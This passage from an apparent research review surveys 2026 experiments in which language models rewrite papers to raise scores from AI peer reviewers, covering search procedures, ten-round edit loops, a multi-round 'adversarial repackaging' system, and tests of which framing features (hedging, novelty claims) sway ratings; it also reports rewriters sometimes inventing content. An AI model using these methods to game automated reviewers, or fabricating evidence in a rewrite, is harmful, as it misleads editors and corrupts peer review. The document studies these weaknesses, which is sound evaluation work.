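Papers with lower starting scores gained more. Scores rose significantly for more than half of the papers that the AI reviewer had rated below 4, by at least 1.25 points on average. Among papers rated between 4 and 7, fewer than 30% had significant increases, and the gain was around 0.75 points. Scores in individual reviews sometimes rose from 3 (reject) to 6 (just above the acceptance threshold).

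Whether a human or an AI wrote the paper also seemed to matter. The two more faithful kinds of rewrite raised scores more easily for human-written papers. Among low-rated papers, exaggerated abstracts succeeded more often for AI-written ones. Li and colleagues suggest that AI-written papers may already be close to the style AI reviewers favour, so a faithful rewrite has less to add. But one of the four groups in this comparison has only about 12 samples, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

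When either kind of faithful rewrite succeeded, a paper's eight ratings also agreed more closely. Li and colleagues worry that an editor would take this agreement as a sign that the verdict is reliable. But part of the closer agreement may come from how they define success. Closely clustered ratings pass a significance test more easily, so papers with scattered ratings are less likely to count as successes.

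Scores for the journal papers were harder to raise. Li and colleagues tried only their most effective kind of rewrite on them, a new abstract written from a summary of the paper. Gemini 3 Flash rated four of the 20 papers significantly higher, with an average gain of 0.66 points, and GPT 5.4 Mini rated one significantly higher. Chance alone would produce about one success in 20, so the GPT result is no evidence of an effect. The probability of four successes by chance alone is under 2%.

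Li and colleagues point out that the journal papers are about twice as long, so the abstract makes up only 1.5% of the text, compared with 3.5% in the conference papers. Another possible reason is that the journal had already accepted these papers, so they may have started with higher ratings and had less room to rise.

Two features of the setup limit how far the results apply. The team removed all appendices and gave the reviewer plain text instead of a PDF, which gives the abstract more weight than it would have in a full submission. They also set the models to use little reasoning before answering. A reviewer that reasons for longer might depend less on the abstract, but the experiment did not test this.

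### Ten rounds of small edits

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which used 984 papers from 2024 and 2025 that had gone through ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for computational linguistics conferences. About a third of the papers had been unsuccessful. Reviewers in this system rate papers from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

In each round, one open model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed the paper, chose a type of edit from a fixed list and proposed a change. In a separate call, the same model checked that the edit was of a permitted type and matched the text it was supposed to replace. After ten rounds, the team compared the final rating with the first one. They tried three settings, and as a control they had the model review the unedited papers ten times.

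| Setting | Rating fell | Unchanged | Rating rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits (control) | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Fabrication allowed | 28% | 36% | 36% |

Ratings rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic edits, but they also rose for 27% in the control, which had no edits. The edits therefore added about nine percentage points to the share of papers whose ratings rose and took about six points off the share whose ratings fell. This effect is statistically significant but small by the usual conventions. It was larger for rejected papers, with ratings rising for 42% and falling for 19%. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that weaker papers' ratings are easier to raise.

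Hatzel and colleagues adapted the rewriting instructions from Baumann and colleagues, removing the parts that could lead to changes of substance. The remaining instructions had almost no effect on scores, and the difference didn't reach the team's strict threshold for significance. Much of the original 0.45-point gain may therefore have come from added content rather than style.

Two other results count against that explanation. The cosmetic-only setting, which forbade changes of substance, worked better than the adapted instructions. Permission to fabricate had a significant effect only on rejected papers, and even there cosmetic edits did better. The model rarely used that permission to invent evidence and mostly added detail about methods. Hatzel and colleagues think that its safety training may have kept it from inventing more, or that the additions contradicted other parts of the paper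 and the next review penalised this. So Baumann and colleagues' rewriter did invent material, but that may not be what raised the scores.

Much of the gap between this experiment and the others probably also arises because each edited version replaced the previous one, even if its rating was lower. The systems of Li and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues discard versions that score worse. An author using Hatzel and colleagues' method could also return to the original after a bad result, and would then do better than the table suggests. But with only one review per version, the author would often be reacting to random variation in the ratings.

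The study covers one fairly small model, so it can't show that stronger reviewers are equally hard to move.

### Revising the whole paper

Yang and colleagues' adversarial repackaging is the most elaborate method. Each paper starts with three AI reviews. A language model then works through up to eight rounds, each with the same steps:

1. It reads the current reviews and lists the criticisms and strengths that recur in them.
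2. It chooses among more than 20 kinds of presentation edit, according to which criticisms remain. It avoids edits that made earlier reviews worse and protects whatever the reviewer has praised.
3. It edits the source file, and the AI reviewer writes three reviews of the new PDF.
4. Another model compares the new reviews with the original ones and judges whether the praise has grown and the criticism has softened.

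The system keeps the new version only if the praise has clearly increased, the criticism hasn't become much harsher, and a combined score beats the best version so far. The rating makes up 80% of that score and the comparison of the review texts 20%.

The team tested this on more than 500 preprints in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, posted up to April 2026. They excluded published papers because the reviewing models might have been trained on them. They also had several models review the candidates beforehand, and kept only papers with sound methods and middling scores. The results therefore apply to papers with some prospect of acceptance, and are little evidence about very weak or very strong ones.

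With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, the average rating rose from 3.80 to 5.27, and 87% of papers gained at least one point. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average rose from 4.18 to 5.42, and 80% of papers gained at least one point. With GPT-5-mini, it rose from 5.12 to 6.03, and 58% did. The study's headline figures, a gain of 1.21 points and a success rate of 75.1%, are averages over the three reviewers.

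On the ICLR form the team used, 5 means just below the acceptance threshold, 6 means just above it, and 8 is a clear "accept". The typical paper thus moved from a rejection to the borderline. Yang and colleagues report that some papers crossed the threshold, but even a gain of one point or more is often too small to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

They also compared their system with simpler methods on a subset of the papers, apparently 60. One was a "research agent" that revised the whole paper, with the same number of rounds and reviews as their system. It used a fixed set of common edits, did not choose them in response to particular criticisms, and lacked the check on the review texts.

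| Method | Average gain, Sonnet 4 | Average gain, Sonnet 4.5 | Papers gaining at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full rewrite (after Baumann and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 30% and 28% |
| Search over the abstract (after Kaneko) | 0.46 | 0.27 | 37% and 30% |
| Research agent | 0.90 | 0.55 | 53% and 42% |
| Adversarial repackaging | 1.53 | 1.02 | 87% and 73% |

The research agent achieved more than half of the full system's gain with either reviewer. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from revising the whole paper over several rounds, which an author could do without an elaborate system. The rest would come from choosing edits based on the reviewer's complaints and rejecting those that lower the score.

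Yang and colleagues conclude that each part of their design is necessary, but their comparison doesn't fully establish this because the methods differ in several ways at once. The single rewrite, for example, lacks both the repeated rounds and the choice of edits. To measure what each part contributes, they would have to remove one part at a time. They also ran the rival methods themselves, and their version of the abstract search was much smaller than the original.

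A third of the pairs failed the team's audit for unchanged content, so some of the 1.21-point gain may also come from bigger claims or added analysis. Unlike Hatzel and colleagues, the team had no unedited control group, but reviewer noise was too low to explain gains of this size.

### Where the gains level off

Better presentation seems to have a limited effect on papers with gaps in their experiments, such as tests on a single dataset or no real-world validation. Yang and colleagues report that ratings of such papers level off around 5.0 to 5.5, with most of the improvement in the first few rounds. They take this as a sign that AI reviewers remain partly sensitive to missing evidence.

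The plateau lies just below the acceptance threshold. If this holds generally, it is reassuring, because a paper that needs another experiment would usually fall short however well its authors describe the ones they have. Rewriting would still help such a paper where scores determine a ranking, since a 5.3 is much closer to the threshold than a 3.8.

The evidence for the plateau is thin, though. Yang and colleagues mention it among their study's limitations and don't say how many papers it is based on. The two Claude reviewers' average scores across all papers, 5.27 and 5.42, fall within the plateau's range, so it might be where a typical paper ends up after eight rounds, whether or not its experiments have gaps. The team could test this by sorting papers by their weaknesses before rewriting them and comparing the final scores.

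One exception is the two-dataset paper in Yang and colleagues' main example, which rose from 3 to 6. Another is a single paper on which Li and colleagues ran a 50-round search. Their normal search had found no significantly better abstract for this paper, but the longer one raised its rating by about one point, on top of an earlier gain of about half a point. Part of that increase was probably luck, but it suggests that a short search can stop well before the score reaches its limit.

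### Other reviewers and other rubrics

An author usually doesn't know which model will review the paper or what instructions it will be given, so rewriting is a practical concern only if a version tuned to one AI reviewer also scores higher with another.

Yang and colleagues tested this by giving finished rewrites to the other two models. The rows in the table show which model did the rewriting and supplied the feedback, and the columns show which model gave the final rating:

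| Rewritten with | Rated by Sonnet 4 | Rated by Sonnet 4.5 | Rated by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

All nine averages are positive. The gain averages 1.50 points between the two Claude models and 0.57 between Claude and GPT. The rating model appears to matter a great deal, since Sonnet 4 raised its scores far more than Sonnet 4.5 did, whichever model did the rewriting.

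The sample was probably tiny, since every value in the table is a whole number of fifteenths, which is what five papers with three reviews each would produce. With so few papers, a gain of 0.13 is indistinguishable from zero, and the differences between cells could change considerably in a larger test. The table also can't separate the effect of the rewriter from that of the feedback, because the same model provided the feedback and did the rewriting. For example, GPT-5-mini's rewrites may have transferred poorly because it is a weaker editor.

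Changing the rubric made less difference. With Sonnet 4.5 as the reviewer, rewrites tuned to the ICLR form gained 1.20 points on that form's 10-point scale. They gained 0.60 points under the NeurIPS guidelines and 0.53 under ICML's, which both use a scale from 1 to 6. These gains are 13%, 12% and 11% of the distance from the lowest to the highest rating. The subset again looks very small, but nothing here suggests that the rewriting exploited a quirk of one form.

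Li and colleagues tested on more papers whether abstracts tuned to GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash also raised scores from the larger models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, within each company's family and across them. They also tried one set of review instructions with almost no guidance and another with much more. Fewer papers' scores rose significantly than in the original setting, but those that did rose by about as much as before. The lower success rate is a better measure of transfer than the stable gain, because the average gain leaves out papers whose scores rose too little to pass the significance test.

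The gain depended on the final reviewer's model family. Abstracts tuned to GPT 5.4 Mini gained more when Gemini rated them, and abstracts tuned to Gemini gained less when GPT rated them. Together with Yang and colleagues' table, this suggests that some models are easier to sway. Li and colleagues regard their transfer results as roughly a lower limit, since they didn't look for abstracts that would suit several reviewers at once. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

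In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, GPT models did all the rewriting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the reviewers. Claude's scores rose less than those of the GPT reviewers. The team notes that this fits self-preference, a model's tendency to rate text from itself or its own family more highly. But GPT reviewers might respond more to rewrites by any model. Adding a Claude rewriter would help separate the two explanations, because self-preference should make Claude's scores rise more for its own rewrites than for GPT's.

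Hatzel and colleagues did not test transfer, so their small effect might be even smaller with a reviewer other than Qwen3.6-35B.

All of these experiments used models from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and AI companies have since released stronger ones. In Baumann and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 was a more effective rewriter than the older GPT-5.1. But in Yang and colleagues' transfer test, rewriting raised scores less with Sonnet 4.5 as the reviewer than with the older Sonnet 4, in all three comparisons. If rewriters and reviewers both improve, the gains could grow or shrink.

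### What it costs

Baumann and colleagues estimate that one full rewrite costs about $0.25. Li and colleagues' search takes about five minutes and costs about $1 for a conference paper of about 7,500 words. Their 38% success rate comes from choosing the best of three kinds of rewrite, which requires three searches and so probably costs closer to $3 per paper. The extended search used about 17 times the normal budget, or roughly $17.

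Yang and colleagues don't report a dollar cost, but their system needs at most 27 reviews per paper, three for the original and three in each of eight rounds. Li and colleagues' usual search uses 120 reviews for each kind of rewrite, and Kaneko's needs thousands of model calls. Yang and colleagues' system also edits the full paper and compares reviews in every round, so it costs more to run than the reviews alone.

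None of these sums would deter an author whose career depends on an acceptance. Li and colleagues also worry about fairness, because authors who can afford longer searches may get higher scores for the same science. But at the prices they report, a large search costs only a few dollars more per paper than a small one, so knowing how to set up a search is probably a bigger advantage at present than being able to pay for it.

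### Which figures can be compared

Yang and colleagues' comparison of four methods is the cleanest, because it used the same papers, reviewers, rubric and success criterion for all four. Comparisons between studies are much rougher, partly because the papers started with different scores. The original papers in Baumann and colleagues' sample averaged 7.3 with the GPT reviewer and 6.1 with Claude. Yang and colleagues' papers mostly started around 4, so their scores had far more room to rise.

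The rating forms also differed. Baumann and colleagues let the reviewer give decimal scores, so a slightly more favorable assessment could raise a score by 0.2. Yang and colleagues' form has fixed steps that don't allow such an increase.

| Result | Share of papers that rose | Average gain | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, four methods on one subset | 28% to 87%, by at least 1 point | 0.25 to 1.53, all papers | Directly with one another, for the same reviewer |
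| Yang and colleagues, full set | 75.1%, by at least 1 point | 1.21, all papers | Closely with the subset: same criterion and form, more papers and one more reviewer |
| Baumann and colleagues, one rewrite | No single figure | 0.45, all papers | Roughly with Yang and colleagues' average gains: different papers, form and starting scores |
| Li and colleagues, abstract only | About 38%, by a significant amount | 1.31 and 0.88, successes only | Not directly with any other average; about 0.50 and 0.33 over all papers if the rest didn't change |
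| Hatzel and colleagues, cosmetic edits | 36%, by any amount | Not given in points | Only with the study's own control, in which 27% rose without edits |
| Kaneko, abstract only | See the reduced rerun by Yang and colleagues | 0.46 and 0.27 in the rerun | The rerun compares directly with Yang and colleagues' other methods, but may understate the original search |

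## Which features of the writing move the score?

Rewriting a whole paper changes its vocabulary, claims and emphasis all at once, so we can't tell from an average gain which change the AI reviewer responded to. Two experiments from 2026 changed one feature at a time and compared versions that increased it with versions that decreased it. In both, the sophistication of the English hardly affected the ratings. The ratings depended on how strongly a paper presented its results and novelty, and cautious wording lowered them more than confident wording raised them.

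### Six features, each pushed both ways

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, ran the larger of the two experiments. They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who rewrote abstracts. They took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, ranging from clear rejections to some of the best papers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in 12 ways, changing one of six features in one of two directions. With the originals and further rewrites that combined features, this made 4,200 manuscripts.

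Five AI reviewers rated them: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each reviewer worked once with normal instructions and once with stricter ones. The table shows the average change from the original's rating across all of these combinations, on a 10-point scale:

| Feature | "Positive" version | "Negative" version | Change, positive | Change, negative | Gap |
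|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | Emphasises the comparisons and patterns in the results | Plays down the advantage over other methods | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty stance | Asserts claims and novelty more firmly | States them more cautiously | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope framing | Claims as broad a scope as the paper supports | Ties claims to the settings tested | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
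| Contribution salience | Announces and signposts the contributions | Weaves them into the narrative | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical register | More formal and explicit | Plainer | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Linguistic complexity | More sophisticated words and sentences | Simpler words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Evidence framing and novelty stance had the largest effects, followed by scope framing. For each of the three, the positive version scored higher than the negative one in more than 100 of the 120 papers. The choice of version also changed how often a paper scored 6 or better, by 13 percentage points for evidence framing, 12 for novelty stance and 9 for scope framing.

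Each gap in the table is based on about 2,400 pairs of ratings. Reviewer noise of around one point per review would add only about 0.03 points of uncertainty to each gap. The effects of signposting and technical register are therefore probably real but small, while the effect of linguistic complexity is indistinguishable from zero.

Under the normal instructions, rewriting by itself raised scores by an average of only 0.003 points across all 12 kinds of rewrite, because gains in one direction cancelled losses in the other. For novelty and scope, the losses were about twice as large as the gains. A paper that limited its claims to the settings it had tested lost 0.29 points, although reviewers usually ask authors to do this.

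The reviewers mostly agreed on which rewrite was better, but not on whether it was better than the original. Under the normal instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 rated the rewrites 0.22 points below the original on average, while Qwen 3.5 Flash rated them 0.11 points above. With a reviewer like Sonnet 5, an assertive rewrite can score higher than a cautious one but still lower than the original.

The gaps also depended on which model did the rewriting. Under the normal instructions, the gap for evidence framing was 0.63 points with Opus 4.8 and 0.30 with GPT-5.5. The figures in the table therefore partly reflect how strongly a model applies an instruction, and a different pair of rewriters could produce larger or smaller gaps.

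The feature with the largest effect is also the one closest to the science. The team told both rewriters to preserve the findings and reported values, but let them edit captions, tables and the discussion of results. The automatic checks covered only items such as citations, labels and graphics. If a rewrite made a comparison less prominent than it was in the original, a reviewer might reasonably have judged the evidence to be weaker. That objection applies much less to novelty stance, which mainly changes how firmly claims are worded.

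The six features also overlap. Making a claim more assertive often makes it sound broader, so the gaps can't simply be added up.

### Do weak papers gain more?

Papers with low initial AI ratings gained the most from rewriting. With the positive evidence framing and normal instructions, papers that the AI reviewer first rated 1 to 3 gained 1.05 points on average, while those first rated 8 to 10 lost 0.19.

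Much of this is probably luck, because in most cases a single AI review determined both the original's group and its baseline score. A paper already near the top of the scale also has little room to rise.

Sorting the papers by their human ratings avoids this problem, because the luck in a human review has nothing to do with the luck in an AI review. The pattern then nearly disappears. The figures below are for rewrites that pushed all six features in the positive direction at once:

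| Rating of the original | Average change, sorted by AI rating | Average change, sorted by human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +1.42 | +0.28 |
| 4 to 5 | +0.51 | +0.23 |
| 6 to 7 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| 8 to 10 | −0.88 | +0.20 |

The last human-rated group has fewer than five papers, so its figure means little. AI and human ratings also agree only loosely, so the right-hand column may not show a real tendency for AI reviewers to be swayed on papers they dislike. But Li, Wang and colleagues found no consistent sign, overall or for single features, that rewriting changes scores less for papers with better human ratings.

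Other evidence is mixed. Hatzel and colleagues found that cosmetic edits worked better on papers that human reviewers had rejected, and random variation in the AI reviews can't explain the difference. In the other experiment, Macharla Vasu and colleagues used 504 papers, half accepted and half rejected. AI reviewers preferred confident wording in both groups, and the preference wasn't consistently stronger in either.

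### All six features at once

Combining the positive versions raised scores less than the best single feature did alone. Under the normal instructions, Opus 4.8's combined rewrite gained 0.29 points, slightly less than the 0.32 it gained by changing only evidence framing. GPT-5.5's combined rewrite gained 0.02 points, against 0.11 for its best single feature. Under the stricter instructions, Opus 4.8's combined rewrite gained 0.46 points, against 0.56 for its best single feature, and GPT-5.5's gained 0.05, against 0.23.

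A model given six aims in one pass may pursue each less thoroughly. Some aims may also conflict, since more elaborate prose can make a strong result harder to spot. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Repeating the combined rewrite raised scores a little more. Opus 4.8's gain under the normal instructions grew from 0.29 to 0.41 points in the second round, and the third round added little. GPT-5.5's gain was only 0.08 points after three rounds.

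The team also tried giving the rewriter an AI review of the paper before the second round. On average, this scored 0.01 to 0.07 points lower than a second round without a review, depending on the rewriter and the instructions. The two procedures started from separately written first drafts, so differences this small are probably due to chance.

This seems to conflict with the gains of about a point or more that Yang and colleagues got with a system built around reviews. But their system used several rounds of feedback from the model that would rate the paper, and it kept only the improvements. Here the rewriter used one review that it had written itself, and all its changes were kept.

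### Polished English

Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared native and non-native versions. The native version had a wider vocabulary, more varied stock academic phrases and more varied sentences. Both were grammatical and good enough to publish.

The native and non-native versions received almost the same overall ratings. Depending on the reviewer, the native version got the higher rating 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the non-native one, and the average ratings differed by at most 0.1 points.

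The result matches the near-zero effect of linguistic complexity in the other experiment, which used different papers, rewriters and reviewers. Together, the two results are good evidence that AI reviewers don't give higher overall ratings for sophisticated English, which is reassuring for researchers who write correct but plain English as a second language. The finding may not hold for papers with grammatical mistakes or confusing sentences, which the team deliberately left out.

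### Confident and cautious wording

Confidence had a much larger effect. All six reviewers preferred the confident version, with few hedges and more boosters, to the cautious one, with many hedges and few boosters:

| Reviewer | Confident rated higher | Cautious rated higher | Ratio | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
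| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |

The ratio shows how consistent a preference is but not how large it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest ratio, but its average ratings for the two versions differ by only 0.41 points. GLM 4.7 has a much lower ratio but a larger difference of 0.78 points.

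Decision flips depend heavily on how close a reviewer's ratings are to the acceptance threshold, which the team set at 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident versions an average of 4.6 and the cautious ones 4.2, so a small change often moved a paper across the threshold. Gemma 3 preferred the confident versions almost as strongly but rated nearly every paper well above the threshold, so hardly any of its decisions changed. The 21.0% flip rate for Sonnet 4.6 is therefore a real risk for a venue that uses that model with that threshold, but it isn't a general estimate of how often confident wording changes a decision.

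Confident wording also affected scores more than native-like English did. For each of 126 papers, the team compared a cautious version in native-like English with a confident version in non-native-like English. All six reviewers scored the confident version higher more often than lower, and the difference was significant for four of them. Sonnet 4.6 rated it higher for 24% of papers and lower for 4%.

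### A penalty for hedging

A preference for confident over cautious versions could mean that the reviewers reward confidence, penalise caution, or both. The cautious versions were much further from the originals in hedging than the confident ones were. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6, or about 10, 6 and 95 hedges respectively in a 7,000-word paper.

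Few authors write like that. When the team ran the same rewriter on a passage from its own paper, the rewriter changed "We therefore evaluate" to "We therefore attempt to assess", although the team had no reason to doubt that it had done the evaluation.

Comparing the rewrites with the originals helps show whether the reviewers reward confidence or penalize caution. All six rated the cautious versions significantly lower than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, by 0.07 and 0.12 points respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated them significantly lower.

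But something else about the rewriting, such as the deleted references to appendices, may have lowered the ratings of both versions and hidden a reward for confidence. The versions with non-native wording provide a useful check. The same model wrote them under the same rules about content, and they have about as many hedges and boosters as the originals, so they show roughly what a rewrite does when it leaves confidence alone. The average ratings were:

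| Reviewer | Original | Non-native wording | Confident | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 1,000 words | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

With every reviewer, the confident version scored within about 0.1 points of the version with ordinary confidence, while the cautious version scored 0.1 to 0.8 points lower. Most of the difference between the confident and cautious versions is therefore a penalty for heavy hedging, and hedging every sentence could lower a paper's score by half a point or more with some reviewers. An author who already writes with ordinary confidence would gain little by sounding surer.

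The results for novelty stance show a similar but weaker pattern. Assertive versions gained 0.19 points over the originals, while cautious ones lost 0.35. Assertive rewriting may gain more here because novelty stance also includes how a paper presents its contribution.

### Taking hedges and boosters apart

The confident and cautious versions differed in both hedges and boosters. To find out which mattered, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had software add or remove these words in the finished rewrites, using word lists and simple rules, and left the rest of the text alone. Three reviewers then compared each edited version with the unedited one:

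| Edit | Change per 1,000 words | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove boosters from the confident version | Boosters from 3.2 to 1.4 | 14% / 15% | 14% / 23% | 28% / 31% |
| Add hedges to the confident version | Hedges from 0.7 to 7.0 | 7% / 23% | 6% / 39% | 26% / 40% |
| Add boosters to the cautious version | Boosters from 0.8 to 2.9 | 7% / 21% | 12% / 23% | 22% / 37% |

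Each pair of numbers gives the share of papers whose edited version scored higher, then the share whose unedited version did.

Hedges seem to affect scores much more than boosters do. Adding hedges lowered scores with all three reviewers, even though the edited text had only about half as many hedges as the cautious version. Removing boosters had a significant effect only with Sonnet 4.6.

The third edit, which added boosters to the cautious version, lowered scores with all three AI reviewers. Scores should have risen if the reviewers reward confident words. Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that the effect of boosters depends on the context. A simpler explanation is that a program that inserts words by rule produces clumsy or contradictory sentences, such as a claim that something "clearly may" be true, and the reviewers mark the paper down for that.

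If so, some of the penalty for added hedges may be a penalty for clumsy insertion. Clumsiness can't explain all of it, because a language model wrote the full cautious versions as fluent prose and they lost points too. A better test would have a model write fluent versions with several levels of hedging, from the originals' 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words up to 7, to find where the penalty begins.

### Reframing and polishing

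Yang and colleagues counted the edits their system made in rounds that produced a new best version. They sorted the edits into narrative restructuring and surface editing. Narrative restructuring changes how a reader interprets the paper, for instance by comparing it differently with earlier work. Surface editing improves the presentation without changing that interpretation.

| Edit | Group | Rounds with this edit that succeeded |
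|---|---|---|
| Repositioning the related work | Narrative | 49.3% |
| Expanding the discussion of results | Narrative | 44.9% |
| Removing self-deprecating words | Surface | 40.0% |
| Reframing the abstract | Narrative | 37.4% |
| Strengthening the list of contributions | Narrative | 36.8% |
| All rounds | | 30.8% |
| Formatting tables | Surface | 29.8% |
| Polishing sentences | Surface | 27.8% |
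| Adding algorithm boxes | Surface | 26.5% |

Yang and colleagues sum this up as "Reframing Beats Polishing". The ranking mostly supports them and fits the finding that more sophisticated English doesn't raise scores. The exception is removing self-deprecating words such as "modest" and "preliminary". They class this as surface editing, but it succeeded more often than two of the narrative edits, which is unsurprising given how hedges affect ratings. Whether an edit changes the story or the surface may matter less than whether it changes how strong the work seems or only tidies the text.

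The ranking is weaker evidence than the two controlled experiments because the system didn't choose edits at random and made several at once. The five most successful edits together appeared an average of nearly three times per paper in the first successful round, so some of the success attributed to each may be due to the others.

An edit's apparent effect also depends on when it was made. A stronger contribution list was part of 87.2% of first successful rounds but worked less well later, when the paper had already improved and further gains were harder. If the system tended to save sentence polishing for later rounds, polishing would look less effective than it is. An expanded discussion can also add real analysis, as it did in the paper that gained a section on computational complexity, so its success isn't due only to framing.

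### Why higher-scoring rewrites also had more hedges

Baumann and colleagues compared the wording of their papers before and after the single-pass rewrites that raised scores. The rewritten papers had more emphasis words ("strong", "robust", "consistent") but also more hedges ("may", "typically", "suggests"), which seems to contradict the claim above that hedges lower scores.

The word comparison describes what changed but doesn't show which changes raised the scores. The rewriting model edited the whole paper, responded to a review and sometimes invented content, so the extra hedges could have lowered the scores slightly while other edits raised them more.

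The number and position of the hedges probably also matter. The cautious versions in the other experiment had nine times as many hedges as the originals, and hedged even plain statements of what the authors had done. Baumann and colleagues' rewriter worked from a list of weaknesses, and at least one of its sets of instructions asked for claims of appropriate scope. A model given these is likely to add a "may" where the reviewer had complained of an overstatement. Yang and colleagues' system can also tone down exaggerated claims to forestall criticism, although their ranking includes no figure for this edit.

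The reviewers' instructions also differed. Baumann and colleagues told their AI reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, which could reduce a penalty for hedging. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told theirs not to give vague or unconvincing sections the benefit of the doubt, which could increase it. However, that instruction doesn't explain the penalty, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a subset of 126 papers, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the confident version 9.0 times as often with the full instructions and 8.8 times as often with a shorter set that left that instruction out.

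Both findings can be true if a few well-placed hedges do little harm, or even help, while hedging throughout a paper lowers its score. Nobody has tested this directly, because the experiments with controlled wording compare ordinary hedging only with at least four times as much.

### Length and complexity

Longer and more complex texts may also get higher AI scores, but the evidence for this is correlational. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite *Which Stylistic Features Fool ChatGPT Research Evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026), which compared ChatGPT's evaluations of research with experts' evaluations. In many fields, linguistic complexity and text length were more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with the experts'.

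This is a correlation across different papers. A longer text may describe more work, and complex language may come with more technical research, so part of the association could reflect the research itself. Comparing ChatGPT's scores with experts' scores helps, since good work should raise both, but the two may favor different kinds of research.

The controlled experiments suggest that the complexity of the language doesn't itself affect the score. When Li, Wang and colleagues rewrote the same paper with more complex or simpler vocabulary and sentences, the average ratings of the two versions differed by 0.01 points. Their reviewers were newer models reading machine learning papers, though, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT in other fields.

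Length has not been tested in this way. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told their rewriter to keep each text about as long as the original. Expanding the discussion, one of the most successful edits in Yang and colleagues' system, adds both text and analysis, so it is unclear whether the reviewers responded to the extra length or the analysis.

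## Why would an AI reviewer mistake framing for merit?

Framing could raise an AI reviewer's score for at least three reasons, which could all apply at once. The reviewer may repeat what a paper claims about itself, it may favour text written by a language model, or it may rely on wording because it can't inspect the work behind the paper. There is some evidence that AI reviewers do each of these, but much less evidence that any of them causes the higher scores.

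### Repeating the paper's own account

Yang and colleagues think that AI reviewers largely repeat a paper's description of itself. They looked for this in both the text of the reviews and the ratings. In each round, the language model judge separately scored the changes in praise and criticism since the original reviews, each from −10 to +10.

Praise grew in 86.1% of rounds, while criticism softened in 68.4% and became harsher in 31.6%. The table shows how often these changes occurred together (the bottom row follows by subtraction):

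| | Criticism softened | Criticism became harsher |
|---|---|---|
| Praise grew | 67.7% | 18.4% |
| Praise did not grow | 0.7% | 13.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are "easier to impress than to convince". That is probably right, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast. Each round edits the best version so far, while the judge always compares the result with the original. Once the system keeps a version that earned more praise, later rounds start with that advantage, so 86.1% does not measure how often a new edit succeeds on its own.

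Criticism should also be harder to remove, because the system couldn't run any experiments, and a reviewer is right to keep asking for one that is missing.

Praise and criticism also tended to change together. When praise didn't grow, criticism almost always became harsher. This looks more like a change in how favourable the whole review is than two separate reactions, although the judge's own overall impression could also produce the pattern.

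The AI reviewers were still taking weaknesses into account. Criticism became harsher in 31.6% of all rounds but in only 15.8% of the rounds in which the rating rose, so ratings were much less likely to rise when the criticism got worse. The 15.8% is still the most worrying figure, because Yang and colleagues take it to mean that new praise outweighed the harsher criticism in those rounds.

All of these figures depend on the judge. Yang and colleagues describe it as separate from the reviewer and the rewriter, but it was the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that served as one of the three reviewers. It did well on pairs of human reviews whose ratings were at least three points apart, and swapping the order of the two reviews changed its verdict in at most 2% of pairs. The differences between rounds are often subtler than a three-point gap, and nobody has measured the judge's accuracy on them.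 People could check its verdicts by reading a sample of the review pairs.

### One paper's rise from 3 to 6

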